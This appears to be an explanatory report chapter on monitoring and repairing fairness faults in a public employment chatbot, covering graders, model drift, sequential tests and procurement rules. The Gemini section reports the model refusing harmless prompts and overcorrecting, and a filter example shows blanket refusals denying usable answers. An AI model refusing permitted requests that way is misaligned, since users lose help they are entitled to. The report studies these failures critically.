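The published scores of three applications all fit this rule. The averages in the last row are not part of NIST's method:

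| | Trip planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary use | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Maximum (NIST's overall score) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Average of the three | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

All the scores come from people, so the pilot doesn't show how well an automated grader would work in such a tree.

### Why the meal planner's scores disagree

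Each of the three applications got its worst score from a different kind of test, so an evaluator who used only one kind would have missed the worst result for two of them.

Greenberg and colleagues suggest three reasons for the meal planner's high score on preset prompts. Ordinary users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the application may handle single automated prompts poorly, or the prompts may not resemble real use. The researchers also warn that the high scores come from small samples.

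Lenient users can't be the cause of the gap, because it is just as wide without their questionnaires. Annotators answered the same five questions about all three kinds of test, and averaging only their published scores gives 6.30 for preset prompts, 3.41 for red teaming and 2.84 for ordinary use.

The other explanations call for different responses. If the application handles single prompts poorly, real users who send one message and leave will get bad answers too. If the eight messages are just odd (one asks for hamburgers "the more raw, the better"), NIST should change the test. Running 50 varied single prompts would help tell these cases apart.

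### Maximum, average or separate scores

A manager who sees only the meal planner's maximum score, 6.30, might delay its release, while one who sees only its average, 4.16, might think it slightly riskier than the TV guide. A manager with all three scores would see that the planner did much better with people than with eight scripted messages, and would ask about the script first.

The case for a maximum is that good results can't cancel out bad ones. Schwartz and colleagues wanted to stop strengths in one area from hiding weaknesses in another, which an average allows. An operator could also lower an average by adding easy tests.

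Using the highest score as the overall score tends to select the one with the most random error. Suppose an application's true score is 3 on every kind of test, and each measurement has a standard error of 1. The highest of three measured scores will then be about 3.85 on average, and the highest of four about 4.03. An operator that runs more kinds of test will therefore look worse even if its application is no riskier. Using the highest score can also hide improvements in the others. If the meal planner's developers halved its red-teaming score, its overall score would still be 6.30.

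NIST's tree uses averages below the top level, and a question can raise these averages without helping to distinguish the applications. In ordinary use, for example, the annotators' scores for superfluous information were 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42, even though the three applications are very different.

NIST doesn't intend the top score to be used alone. Mark Przybocki, a division chief there, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is often insufficient. Greenberg and colleagues advise against using the pilot's scores to rank models, because the scores have no margins of error.

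Separate reporting suits the employment service best because a rate in live traffic, a gap between paired replies and a list of confirmed red-team faults have no common unit. Taking the maximum is still useful for figures of the same kind, such as the rates for different groups, because it highlights the worst-served group.

### What the pilot did not measure

NIST's pilot used stand-in tasks, which are safer and easier to repeat, rather than measuring demographic unfairness directly. Television spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information, and meal planning stood in for harmful bias. *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, August 2024) describes the meal planner's risk as "performance disparities between user subgroups".

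The meal planner's score measures how well it met users' requirements overall, not how equally it served them. An application that ignored every user's allergies would score badly even though it treated everyone alike. One that handled vegetarian diets well and halal diets badly could get a moderate score, because the tree averages over conversations. NIST would have had to score the groups separately to measure the disparity.

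In their June 2024 draft of the plan, Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues asked whether people's exposure to AI-generated information differed between demographic groups. The August version no longer lists that question. The pilot would hardly have provided enough data to answer it anyway, since the published scores for ordinary use come from only 19 testers.

### When raters and the grader disagree

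Westminster City Council in London compares human and automated scores for its own AI systems. Knights, Conlan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES) for AI Assurance*, describe the database it uses and name four patterns by colour. The last column of the table applies them to the employment service:

| Pattern | Human scores | Automated scores | Likely meaning | What the service should do |
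|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | High | High | The system works and the grader can measure it | Let the grader score the bulk and keep checking samples |
| Orange | High | Low | The grader is unreliable | Revise the criterion or the grader before changing the chatbot |
| Yellow | Low | Low | The system has a fault that the grader detects | Repair the chatbot and use the grader to find more cases |
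| Red | Low | High | The grader is hiding a fault | Have people judge this criterion and recheck replies the grader passed |

The council tried this on an assistant that answers questions about its website. Two people and GPT-4.1-nano scored 118 test conversations on seven criteria, and their overall scores were similar on six. GPT-4.1-nano scored conciseness more harshly, which roughly fits the orange pattern. The council then had it score all 865 conversations alone.

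People and the grader can give similar overall scores while flagging different conversations. If people flag six of the 118 for an unjustified refusal and the grader flags six others, their rates are identical even though they disagree about all twelve conversations. The service should therefore also count how often they agree on individual replies.

Another of the council's tests shows how a grader can look better than it is when faults are rare. Eight models searched 721 survey responses for 23 themes, most of which were absent from any given response. Six of the models were significantly more than 80% accurate overall, which looked green, but the results were poor for the themes that were present. The smallest models rarely reported a theme. Llama 3.1 8B found 82.5% of the themes that a human analyst had marked, but only 21.4% of the themes it reported matched the analyst's. Knights and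 colleagues class this pattern as red.

Unfair outputs are usually rare too, so the service should work out the pattern separately for replies that raters consider unfair. It should also do so for each group, since a grader can be green for fluent writers and red for less fluent ones.

### Whether the methods fail independently

Several of the council's models disagreed with the analyst in the same places. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.38 on a measure that combines how many themes a model finds with how many of its finds are right, where 1 is perfect. The scores rose to between 0.67 and 0.78 when Knights and colleagues recalculated them using agreement among at least three of the five better models. The analyst may have overlooked themes, which would be understandable in a task with 16,583 yes-or-no decisions, or the models may share a tendency to report themes that aren't there. The models' agreement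 with one another doesn't show which explanation is right.

The same problem affects a monitoring pipeline that relies on several language models. Suppose two graders each miss 20% of faults and an automated red team misses 50%. If they fail independently, all three miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 2%, of the faults. But if none of them can recognise 10% of the faults, and they fail independently on the rest, all three miss about 10.5%, roughly five times as many, even with the same individual miss rates. An evaluator therefore couldn't detect the increase from those rates alone.

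Shared training data makes such blind spots plausible. If the chatbot has learned to recommend part-time work to a woman who has cared for a parent, a grader trained on similar text may rate the advice as sensible, and an automated red team may not test for it. *StereoTales* showed that choosing graders from different suppliers helps only partly.

According to Schwartz and colleagues' design document, public benchmarks can also lose their value when many AI systems share training data that contains the test material. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that ordinary use is less exposed to this problem because developers can hardly anticipate the varied prompts of thousands of testers. That advantage depends on having many testers, and the ARIA pilot didn't have many.

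Human raters and red teamers are more likely to notice what models miss, provided they don't hand the work to a chatbot. But sharing findings between the methods makes the methods more alike over time. Once the red team's findings have shaped the paired prompts and the raters' disagreements have shaped the criteria, everyone may be looking for the same known faults. The service can limit this by keeping the criteria from some red teamers and by asking some raters what is wrong with a reply before showing them the criteria.

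The service can also test for shared blind spots directly. Former clients could write 100 unfair replies based on bad advice they have received, and the service could mix these with acceptable ones. If the grader misses 20 and the raters miss 10, both should miss about two of the same replies by chance. If both miss the same nine, they probably share a blind spot, and the red team could start its next search with those replies.

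## Repeating the measurements as models and users change

A fairness result describes a chatbot as it was during the test. A week later, the supplier may have changed the model, jobseekers may be asking about different things, and the grader may have become stricter. The employment service therefore has to repeat its measurements, and each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm.

### One test, run three times

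The clearest evidence that the results of a single audit go out of date comes from *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), which repeated the same test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Language models playing a venture capital investor read a start-up's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The 36 founder names signalled two genders and six origins, and each founder had attended one of six universities, three of them elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua). Every model made 5,400 decisions per pitch, and the three runs totalled 248,400 calls to models from five providers.

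Facchini tested four models in 2025. By the following September, Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the access route the test used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name, and it answered differently. The table gives some of the effects on the amount it invested, in standard deviations:

| Effect on GPT-4.1's investment | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
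|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | +0.47 | +0.37 | +0.38 |
| Female founder | +0.18 | +0.22 | +0.18 |
| French name (compared with White American) | +0.30 | 0.00 | +0.07 |
| Chinese university (compared with US) | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university (compared with US) | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The prompts were identical, character for character, so the change can't have come from the test itself. Taken together, the nine effects Facchini measured differed between the two Septembers by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). No single effect did once the analysis allowed for nine comparisons and only 36 names, so the evidence about which effects changed is weaker.

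The preference for elite universities persisted through every change of model. It appeared in all 16 runs on the original pitch, and in 33 of the 36 combinations of six models and six pitches that Facchini tried in October. Its size on the original pitch ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations. Facchini used this preference because it was large enough to track, and doesn't claim that it is unfair, since investors might have good reasons for it.

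The preference could also change form. In 2025 DeepSeek's model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave those it funded €30,435 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only €9,403 more. An auditor who tracked only the amounts would have reported a big improvement, although the gap in funding rates had grown almost fivefold. The employment service could make the same mistake if it tracked suggested salaries but not refusals.

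Three of the four comparisons between a model and its successor span a year, so they mix the effect of the new model with anything else that changed during that year. Facchini also repeated the measurement of each model only once within five weeks, which is not enough to show how much a model's results normally vary. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 0.71 to 0.88 in those five weeks, and nobody outside the company can tell whether that was a real change or noise.

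### Version drift and product drift

Facchini calls it version drift when the model stays the same but the provider delivers it differently, for instance with new infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind a name. On 8 October 2026, for example, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced the switch in a changelog, but customers who looked only at the replies would not have known. Facchini can't tell which kind of drift affected GPT-4.1, because the 2025 data don't record which model answered.

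Such changes are common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes at 29 of the 189 model endpoints (the addresses to which programs send requests) that were checked every hour for over four months. Almost all involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable because their files are public.

Providers' promises offer little protection. OpenAI and Mistral both say they give six months' notice for models of the kind Facchini tested, but each gave three months for its model in the study. None of the contracts Facchini read guaranteed a stable model.

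The paper makes three main proposals. Auditors should test a whole class of models, because a bias that many models share will probably outlast any one of them. Providers should state in every response which model version produced it. A change of model should trigger a new audit, however recent the last one was.

The third proposal is the most useful to the employment service. Testing a class of models would show which biases to expect, but not how large they are in the service's own chatbot. Version records would show when a model has been replaced but can miss version drift, as with Claude Fable 5.1, whose reported version was the same in both runs. The service should keep the same model version where the supplier allows it, log the version with every reply, and still check the replies themselves.

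*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to detect that a model has changed. The method looks for "border inputs", prompts on which even a tiny change to the model can shift the answers dramatically, then sends them regularly and compares the answers. It costs a thirtieth as much as the next best method that needs only the model's output. A detected change doesn't show that the model has become less fair, but it is a reason to run the fairness tests early.

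### What else changes

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the model as one of several things that can change in a deployed system, along with users' prompts, the documents the system retrieves, the tools it uses, feedback from users, and the policy on refusals.

The overall rate of unfair answers can change because users ask about different topics. Suppose a chatbot gives unfair answers to 2% of CV requests and 10% of salary questions. If salary questions make up 10% of the traffic and CV requests the rest, the overall rate is 2.8%. If a new minimum wage raises the share of salary questions to 30%, the overall rate becomes 4.4%, although the chatbot answers as before. The service can separate this effect from changes in the chatbot's answers by also calculating the rate with last year's mix of topics.

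The mix of inputs can distort measured disparities even more. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, split one set of online comments among 20 simulated auditors, who all tested the same model for differences in how often it flagged comments about two groups as toxic. On a scale from −1 to 1, the middle 90% of their results spanned 0.14 when the auditors had similar comments and 1.81 when the comments differed strongly. In the second case, many auditors found a disparity in the opposite direction.

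The service controls its own system prompts and filters, so it can log every edit and avoid making two at once. If it rewrites the system prompt in the same week the supplier updates the model, it will struggle to tell which change caused a new disparity.

In the earlier parental-leave example, the share of raters who objected to the chatbot's advice depended on how many of them had taken such leave themselves. A change in who is recruited could therefore look like a change in the chatbot. The service can keep the makeup of its panels fixed and have each new panel rate 50 outputs that previous panels judged.

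Once test prompts are public, later models may be trained on them and learn to answer them well without becoming fairer in general. The service could keep half its fixed prompts private and write a few new ones on the same themes every quarter. If a new model does much better on the old prompts than on the new ones, it may have been trained on the old ones. New prompts can also be harder or easier than the old ones, so the service should run both sets on the current model before retiring any prompts.

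### Telling a changed chatbot from a changed grader

If the grader's supplier updates it at the end of September, October's figures can jump even if the chatbot hasn't changed. Suppose the flagged rate rises from 13.5% to 17.6% for this reason. With the old grader's sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%, the usual correction gives an estimated true rate of 10.9%, up from 5%, and the service's operators would wrongly conclude that unfair outputs had doubled.

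To compare an old grader with its replacement, a monitoring team needs a frozen set of old outputs with human labels that never change. Both graders score this set. If the old grader is no longer available, the team can use its stored verdicts on the same outputs.

| Frozen set | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Flags among 200 unfair outputs | 160 (80%) | 170 (85%) |
| Flags among 200 acceptable outputs | 20 (10%) | 28 (14%) |

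The chatbot's current behaviour can't affect these figures, so the difference must come from the grader. Correcting October's rate with the new sensitivity of 85% and specificity of 86% gives about 5%, the same as before.

Having both graders score the same outputs also makes the comparison more precise. If, out of 200 acceptable outputs, the new grader flags ten that the old one passed and passes two that the old one flagged, the four-point difference in their flag rates has a margin of error of about 3.3 points. With a separate set of 200 for each grader, the margin would be 6.4 points, too wide for the service to detect the difference.

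#### How well this works

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) turned the idea into a continuous monitor and tested it on simulated streams of 1,200 chatbot answers, in which something changed after the 300th. After every fifth answer, the grader scored one of 200 frozen answers. When Li replaced the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, scores rose by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor correctly attributed the change to the grader in all 60 runs. With only 50 frozen answers, and one scored after every twentieth chatbot answer, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs.

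A stricter grader is harder to identify, because a worse chatbot would also lower the scores. Li told the same model to choose the lower score when in doubt. The monitor correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly attributed it to the chatbot in the other 10. To get this result, it had to wait for up to 300 more answers after an alarm about the chatbot, to see whether the frozen set also raised an alarm. With a wait of 50 answers, it wrongly attributed the change to the chatbot 29 times. If both alarms go off, the monitor reports only that the grader has changed, so the service would have to measure the chatbot again with the new grader.

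Li's monitor pools all topics, so it is weak at detecting a grader that has changed on only one topic. A fairness monitor's frozen set should contain outputs from every group being compared, because an update that makes the grader stricter only on misspelt requests would create a false disparity. People also have to relabel the set if the service changes its definition of demeaning advice.

A frozen set can't show how accurately the grader scores new kinds of text. If a new model writes longer CVs, the grader may make more mistakes on them while its scores on the old outputs stay the same. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested corrections to graders' confidence scores across eight kinds of task. Corrections fitted on one task did harm in 34% of cases when applied to another. A simpler correction fitted to just 16 labels from the new task did harm in 9%.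 The service therefore needs a fresh check sample after every model change, as well as the frozen set.

### How false alarms add up

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. If the service runs independent tests on 20 groups, the chance of at least one false alarm in each round is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If it tests a single group every week, the chance over a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Testing all 20 groups every week would produce about 52 false alarms a year.

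In practice, tests often share data, because one person can belong to several groups and a rolling average reuses last week's data. This overlap changes the rate of false alarms but doesn't eliminate them. Li repeated an ordinary statistical test on a rolling window of grader scores each time a new score arrived, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 groups, each test must be significant at 0.25%, and the chance of any false alarm in the round is at most 5%. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the strongest result with 5% ÷ 20, the next with 5% ÷ 19, and so on, and stops at the first that fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of alarms that are false, which suits a service that checks every alarm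 anyway.

Testing at 0.25% instead of 5% requires about 1.9 times as many outputs per group to keep the same 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Correcting for 20 groups still leaves a 5% risk of a false alarm in every weekly round, so false alarms would continue to accumulate over the year. Dividing the 5% among all 1,040 tests in a year would take about three times as many outputs as an uncorrected test, and the correction would cover only that year.

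### Control charts

Factories have long used control charts to detect the same problem in machines that slowly go out of adjustment. A control chart plots a measurement over time, with limits around its normal value, usually three standard errors either way. If the chatbot's flagged rate is normally 13.5%, the limits for a monthly sample of 3,000 conversations are 11.6% and 15.4%. For the roughly 360 conversations that come from less fluent writers, the limits are 8.1% and 18.9%.

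Statisticians judge a control chart by its average run length, the average number of measurements before an alarm. This number should be high while the true rate is stable and low once it shifts. A chart with limits three standard errors from the baseline raises a false alarm about once in 370 measurements. But if the true rate moves by one standard error and stays there, the chart takes 44 measurements on average to raise an alarm.

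A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is better at finding small, lasting changes because it adds them up. Let *z* be the latest measurement's distance above normal, in standard errors. The chart updates a running total *S* by the rule

new *S* = max(0, old *S* + *z* − 0.5)

and raises an alarm when *S* passes 5. A second total does the same for falls. Ordinary ups and downs mostly cancel out, while a lasting rise of one standard error adds about 0.5 each time. This chart raises a false alarm about once in 465 measurements but finds the one-error shift after about 10. For a monthly chart, that is ten months instead of nearly four years. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) found a similar division of labour in medical imaging, where three-error limits worked for spotting single odd images and CUSUM for gradual drift.

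These run lengths hold only if the service knows the normal value and its spread. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) used CUSUM to monitor gaps in error rates between groups of simulated patients. Whether the chart raised false alarms or missed real changes depended far more on the simulated set of patients than on the disease. A threshold that worked for one set failed on another. The data were synthetic, but the same is plausibly true of chatbots, so the service should set its limits from several months of its own results.

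### Sequential tests by betting

Another approach allows the service to look at the results as often as it likes. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, imagine a sceptic who bets that a system is unfair. The sceptic starts with a stake of 1 and puts money on each comparison before seeing the result. After each one, the money is multiplied by

1 + λ × (result for group A − result for group B)

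where λ, between −1 and 1, is the size and direction of the bet. For paired prompts, the result is 1 if the grader flags the reply and 0 if not. With λ = 0.5, the sceptic's money grows by half when the grader flags only the woman's reply, halves when it flags only the man's, and otherwise stays the same.

If both replies are equally likely to be flagged, the sceptic can't expect to profit. By a theorem of Jean Ville, the probability that the sceptic's money *ever* reaches 20 times the starting stake is then at most 1 in 20. If the service raises an alarm at that level, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, whether it checks the money once a year or after every reply.

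In the career-break fault from the previous section, the chatbot recommended part-time work to about 17% of women and 6% of men. If the grader flagged exactly those replies, a sceptic betting with λ = 0.5 would need about 100 pairs to reach 20. A gap between 12% and 10% would take about 2,900 pairs, even with the best possible λ. Chugg and colleagues prove that the expected number of pairs grows roughly with one over the square of the gap. Because the sceptic doesn't know the gap in advance, Chugg and colleagues' method adjusts λ after each result.

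On data about credit, income and health insurance, the betting test stayed within its stated rate of false alarms, while ordinary tests repeated on each new batch far exceeded theirs. The betting test usually takes somewhat longer to detect a change. In Li's experiment with the stricter grader, it raised the alarm after 370 answers and the rolling test after 138, but the rolling test's speed is of little use because it also raises the alarm in most streams where nothing has changed.

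The guarantee limits false alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by a biased grader. If the grader wrongly flags replies to less fluent writers more often than replies to fluent ones, the sceptic will eventually win enough from the grader's mistakes to raise an alarm. The service has to bet on corrected results or have people check the replies behind an alarm.

A long fair period causes another problem, because the sceptic may have lost most of the stake by the time the chatbot becomes unfair. A variant for detecting changes solves this by opening a new bet at every step and adding up the winnings. In the version in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), however, an alarm level of 20 guarantees only that false alarms will come at least 20 observations apart on average, and even that holds only approximately.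 If each reply is an observation, the level has to be in the thousands to keep false alarms rare. The advantage is that the monitor can learn what to bet on. For example, a language model can generate the hypothesis that replies now mention childcare more often, and the monitor bets on that from then on.

### Small groups and the cost of waiting

Small groups make the choice between false alarms and delay harder. With 360 live conversations a month from less fluent writers, the service has at least an 80% chance of detecting a gap in flagged rates only if the gap is 5.4 points or more. It is more likely to miss a smaller gap. Roy and colleagues point out that a clean result looks the same whether there is no disparity or the group is too small to show one. The service should therefore print, next to every result, the smallest gap it could have detected.

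The service also shouldn't raise an alarm over trivial gaps. Chugg and colleagues allow for a tolerance, such as two points, by having the sceptic win only on the part of the gap above that tolerance. But the closer the true gap is to the tolerance, the longer the test takes. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) found in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* that audits of such borderline systems often ran out of queries before reaching a verdict, so the service must be able to report "undecided" as a result.

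Monitoring 20 groups at once with a total false-alarm risk of 5% requires raising each group's alarm level from 20 to 400. This only doubles the typical wait, from about 100 pairs to 200 in the career-break example, because the money grows by multiplication. But the career-break fault affected about 66 women a month, and for a rare group the extra pairs could take many months to arrive in live traffic.

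Two stages are a better compromise. When a group's bet reaches 5 times its stake, the service runs a few hundred new paired prompts for that group, which costs little because the grader scores them. It then starts a new bet on the results and calls in human raters only if that bet reaches 20 times its stake. A fair chatbot has at most a 20% chance of triggering the first stage and at most a 5% chance of then failing the second, so it has at most a 1% chance of failing both. The small group no longer has to supply all the evidence, although the paired prompts can't reveal faults that depend on how its members write.

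### A workable schedule

The service can spread its monthly plan over the year like this:

| When | What the service does |
|---|---|
| Every day | Log the versions of the model, system prompt, filters and grader; send a few border inputs |
| Every week | Run a quarter of the 300 fixed pairs and update the bets |
| Every month | Grade the live sample and the replays; rerun the grader on the frozen set; have raters judge 300 outputs on facts and 100 contested ones |
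| Every quarter | Run a red-team exercise of about 192 attempts; replace some fixed prompts; have new raters judge 50 old outputs |
| Every year | Relabel the frozen set and review the criteria |

Some events require new measurements before the next scheduled round. The service should run the fixed pairs and a sample of replays within days of a new model, a redirected model name, an edited system prompt or filter, a new memory feature or an alarm from the border inputs. It should run any new grader on the frozen set before anyone compares that grader's figures with last month's. If the service opens the chatbot to a new group of users, such as recent refugees, it needs new paired prompts and a check sample for that group.

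After a provider announces that it will retire a model, the service can run the old and new models side by side for a few weeks or months. Facchini could do this only for OpenAI's models, so that is the only comparison not mixed up with a year of other changes. The service should send both models the same requests on the same day and have raters judge the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

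The red team should test the new model before jobseekers use it, and spend part of its time looking for new faults. The fixed pairs already cover the known ones, but a new model may have stopped recommending part-time work to carers and started steering older applicants away from training.

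## Acting on a finding and reporting it

The employment service has confirmed that its chatbot recommends unwanted part-time work to about 17% of women and 6% of men who have taken a career break to care for someone. The service now has to decide how urgent the fault is, find out which part of the chatbot causes it, and make sure the repair doesn't leave other users worse off.

### How serious the fault is

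Severity depends on what a person loses and whether she can notice it in time. A woman who applies only for part-time jobs may earn less for years without ever learning that the advice was unfair. Reach is the number of people affected, here about 66 women a month. The service should rate severity and reach separately, because multiplying them into one score could rank a slightly colder greeting to 5,000 users above advice that costs 66 women part of their income.

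This fault is serious enough to act on before the repair is ready. Counsellors could take over the roughly 1,000 monthly conversations about care breaks, which would take 83 hours a month at five minutes each. The service should also write to all the women who have already had the advice, because nobody can tell which of them would have got it even at the men's rate. Of the 600 women who ask each month, about 102 get the advice, and 36 of those would have got it at the men's rate.

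### Finding the layer responsible

The advice could come from the model, the system prompt, a filter or the documents that the chatbot retrieves before it answers. To find out, the service sends the same 400 requests under both names again, leaving out one layer at a time:

| Version tested | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chatbot | 17% | 6% | 11 points |
| Without the filter | 17% | 6% | 11 points |
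| Without the system prompt | 16% | 6% | 10 points |
| Without retrieved documents | 7% | 5% | 2 points |

The chatbot has been retrieving a leaflet that advises mothers returning to work to start part-time, and following that advice for Anna but not for Thomas. The one-point change without the system prompt is too small to interpret, because with 400 requests per name the gap can shift by five or six points by chance.

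Removing one layer at a time won't reveal the cause if two layers each produce the gap on their own, because the remaining layer still produces it. The service should therefore test the bare model too. If the gap appears there, only the supplier can remove the cause, and the service can only counteract it or switch models.

### Choosing a repair

The best fix is to rewrite the leaflet so that it addresses carers of either sex and includes full-time options. The service could instead tell the chatbot never to suggest part-time work after a career break, but then it wouldn't suggest part-time work to people who want it. Withholding the stored name from the chatbot would help only users whose messages don't reveal their gender.

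A filter is tempting because it is quick. Suppose the service blocks every reply that mentions both part-time work and family care, and shows the user a standard refusal instead. Out of 400 requests under each name, the results are:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted part-time advice | 68 | 8 | 24 | 4 |
| Refusal | 0 | 100 | 0 | 28 |
| Usable answer | 332 | 292 | 376 | 368 |

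The filter has cut the gap in unwanted advice from 11 points to 1. But it has also blocked 40 good replies to women and 8 to men, because the chatbot mentions part-time work to women more often, even in good replies that list it last among several options. As a result, 73% of women now get a usable answer, compared with 92% of men, and the gap in usable answers has grown from 11 points to 19. A perfect filter, which blocked only bad replies, would have left this gap at 11 points, because users whose replies were blocked would still have had no usable answer.

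### Gemini's images of people

Google ran into both overcorrection and needless refusals when it added images of people to its Gemini chatbot in February 2024, and it switched them off about three weeks later. Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president responsible, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when a user asked for football players or someone walking a dog.

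Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning didn't account for requests where a range is clearly wrong. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) reported that users got images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. Many users were also angry that Gemini apparently refused to show white people. Google's Prabhakar Raghavan denies that the company meant Gemini to refuse to show any group. He writes that the model became much more cautious over time than Google had intended and mistook some harmless prompts for sensitive ones.

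Raghavan describes the tuning but not the tests, so readers can only infer what the tests missed. The feature would have passed a test that checked only whether general requests returned a varied group of people. Google also needed to test requests that specify who should appear, such as Raghavan's examples of a Black teacher and a white veterinarian, and requests where the historical setting determines this. If the model really became more cautious over time, one round of tests before launch could have missed the refusals even with good prompts.

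Google had built the Gemini feature on an image model called Imagen 2, but Raghavan traces the first error to the tuning of the feature, so tests of Imagen 2 alone might well have found nothing.

### Testing the repair

The service should rerun the original 400 pairs with the same grader and criteria. It also needs new pairs on the same theme, because whoever made the repair had seen the old ones. Suppose the chatbot now gives the unwanted advice to 6% of both women and men. With 400 requests under each name, the measured gap of zero has a margin of error of 3.3 points, even before allowing for the grader's mistakes. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 4,300 requests under each name.

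Gemini's failure suggests testing the repair on a second set of requests, for which the old behaviour was right. For the service, these are requests from people who say they want part-time work. If the chatbot now pushes them towards full-time posts, the repair has gone too far. The service should also run its routine fixed pairs and compare refusals group by group, in case the repair has shifted the harm to another group, such as older applicants. It should keep the old versions of the leaflet and the system prompt so that it can undo the repair the same day.

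### Who should hear about it

The supplier needs the exact requests, the replies and the model version, particularly if the fault is in the model. Counsellors need to know which advice to distrust until the fault is repaired. The service should give the public the figures for each group before and after the repair, including refusals, and can publish them with its Fairness Card.

Users also report problems. They found Gemini's errors quickly because a picture of a Black Viking looks wrong without a comparison. Unequal job advice rarely draws complaints, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a repair worked. A report button is still useful if the reports reach testers who can turn each one into paired prompts.

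Laws and government contracts add duties of their own. They differ in what they ask operators to measure and in what they mean by "unbiased":

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Measurement | Meaning of "unbiased" |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memo M-26-04 | In force until December 2027 unless extended | Documents at purchase; continuing tests only if an agency asks about them | Truthful and politically neutral |
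| Federal Trade Commission statement | Proposal | None | Pursuing the accuracy users expect, with no hidden aims |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Main requirements start in December 2027 | Continuing, throughout the system's life | No unlawful discrimination |
| New York City Local Law 144 | In force | One audit a year | Similar selection rates across groups |

### The US procurement memo

Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, sets out what federal agencies must request when they buy a large language model. Russell Vought directs the White House's budget office, and the memo, known as M-26-04, carries out a presidential order against "woke AI". Every vendor has to provide at least:

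- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the memo's principles, which can be as simple as an inbox

An agency that plans a sensitive use may also request the system prompts, the types of output that filters block, and details of any red teaming that continuously checks the model for bias. It can ask for the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests (the memo's example is paired prompts on political topics) and for benchmark scores for accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions. A vendor that didn't develop the model may have to disclose any prompts or filters it has added. These items cover most of the layers that the service had to test one by one, but the memo doesn't set a passing standard for any of them.

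Vought's memo tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to reveal sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It also allows flexibility because agencies often buy through resellers, who can pass on only what the developer is willing to share. Both reasons are sound, but neither would stop a vendor from letting an outsider send test prompts to the finished product, which doesn't require access to the weights.

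Hickok's (2026) main objection in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* is similar. Vendors assess themselves and can tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks. An earlier procurement memo requires independent evaluation, but M-26-04 doesn't mention it. Hickok, whose organisation campaigns for AI safeguards, also points out that agencies have to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most of the big developers already had contracts. Under M-26-04, though, an agency should make the change before it uses an option to extend a contract.

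Hickok also complains that user reports usually reach only the vendor, which then judges its own product. She would prefer a public reporting system. The memo partly addresses this by requiring agencies to set up their own procedures for staff to report violations, though it doesn't specify who should investigate them. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract for default.

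### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

Fixing a fairness problem might create legal trouble in the United States. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed treating some changes to AI outputs as deception. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was open for comment until 31 July and is still a proposal, with no effective date.

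The FTC argues that because AI companies market their systems as accurate and objective, a company deceives users if it secretly steers answers towards other goals. Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that this could include training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers. The FTC's announcement (2026) singles out Colorado's AI law, which the agency says appears to force companies to alter outputs for ideological reasons. Ordinary mistakes are mostly exempt. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), a company could reduce its risk by telling users clearly, and not in the small print, what it is doing.

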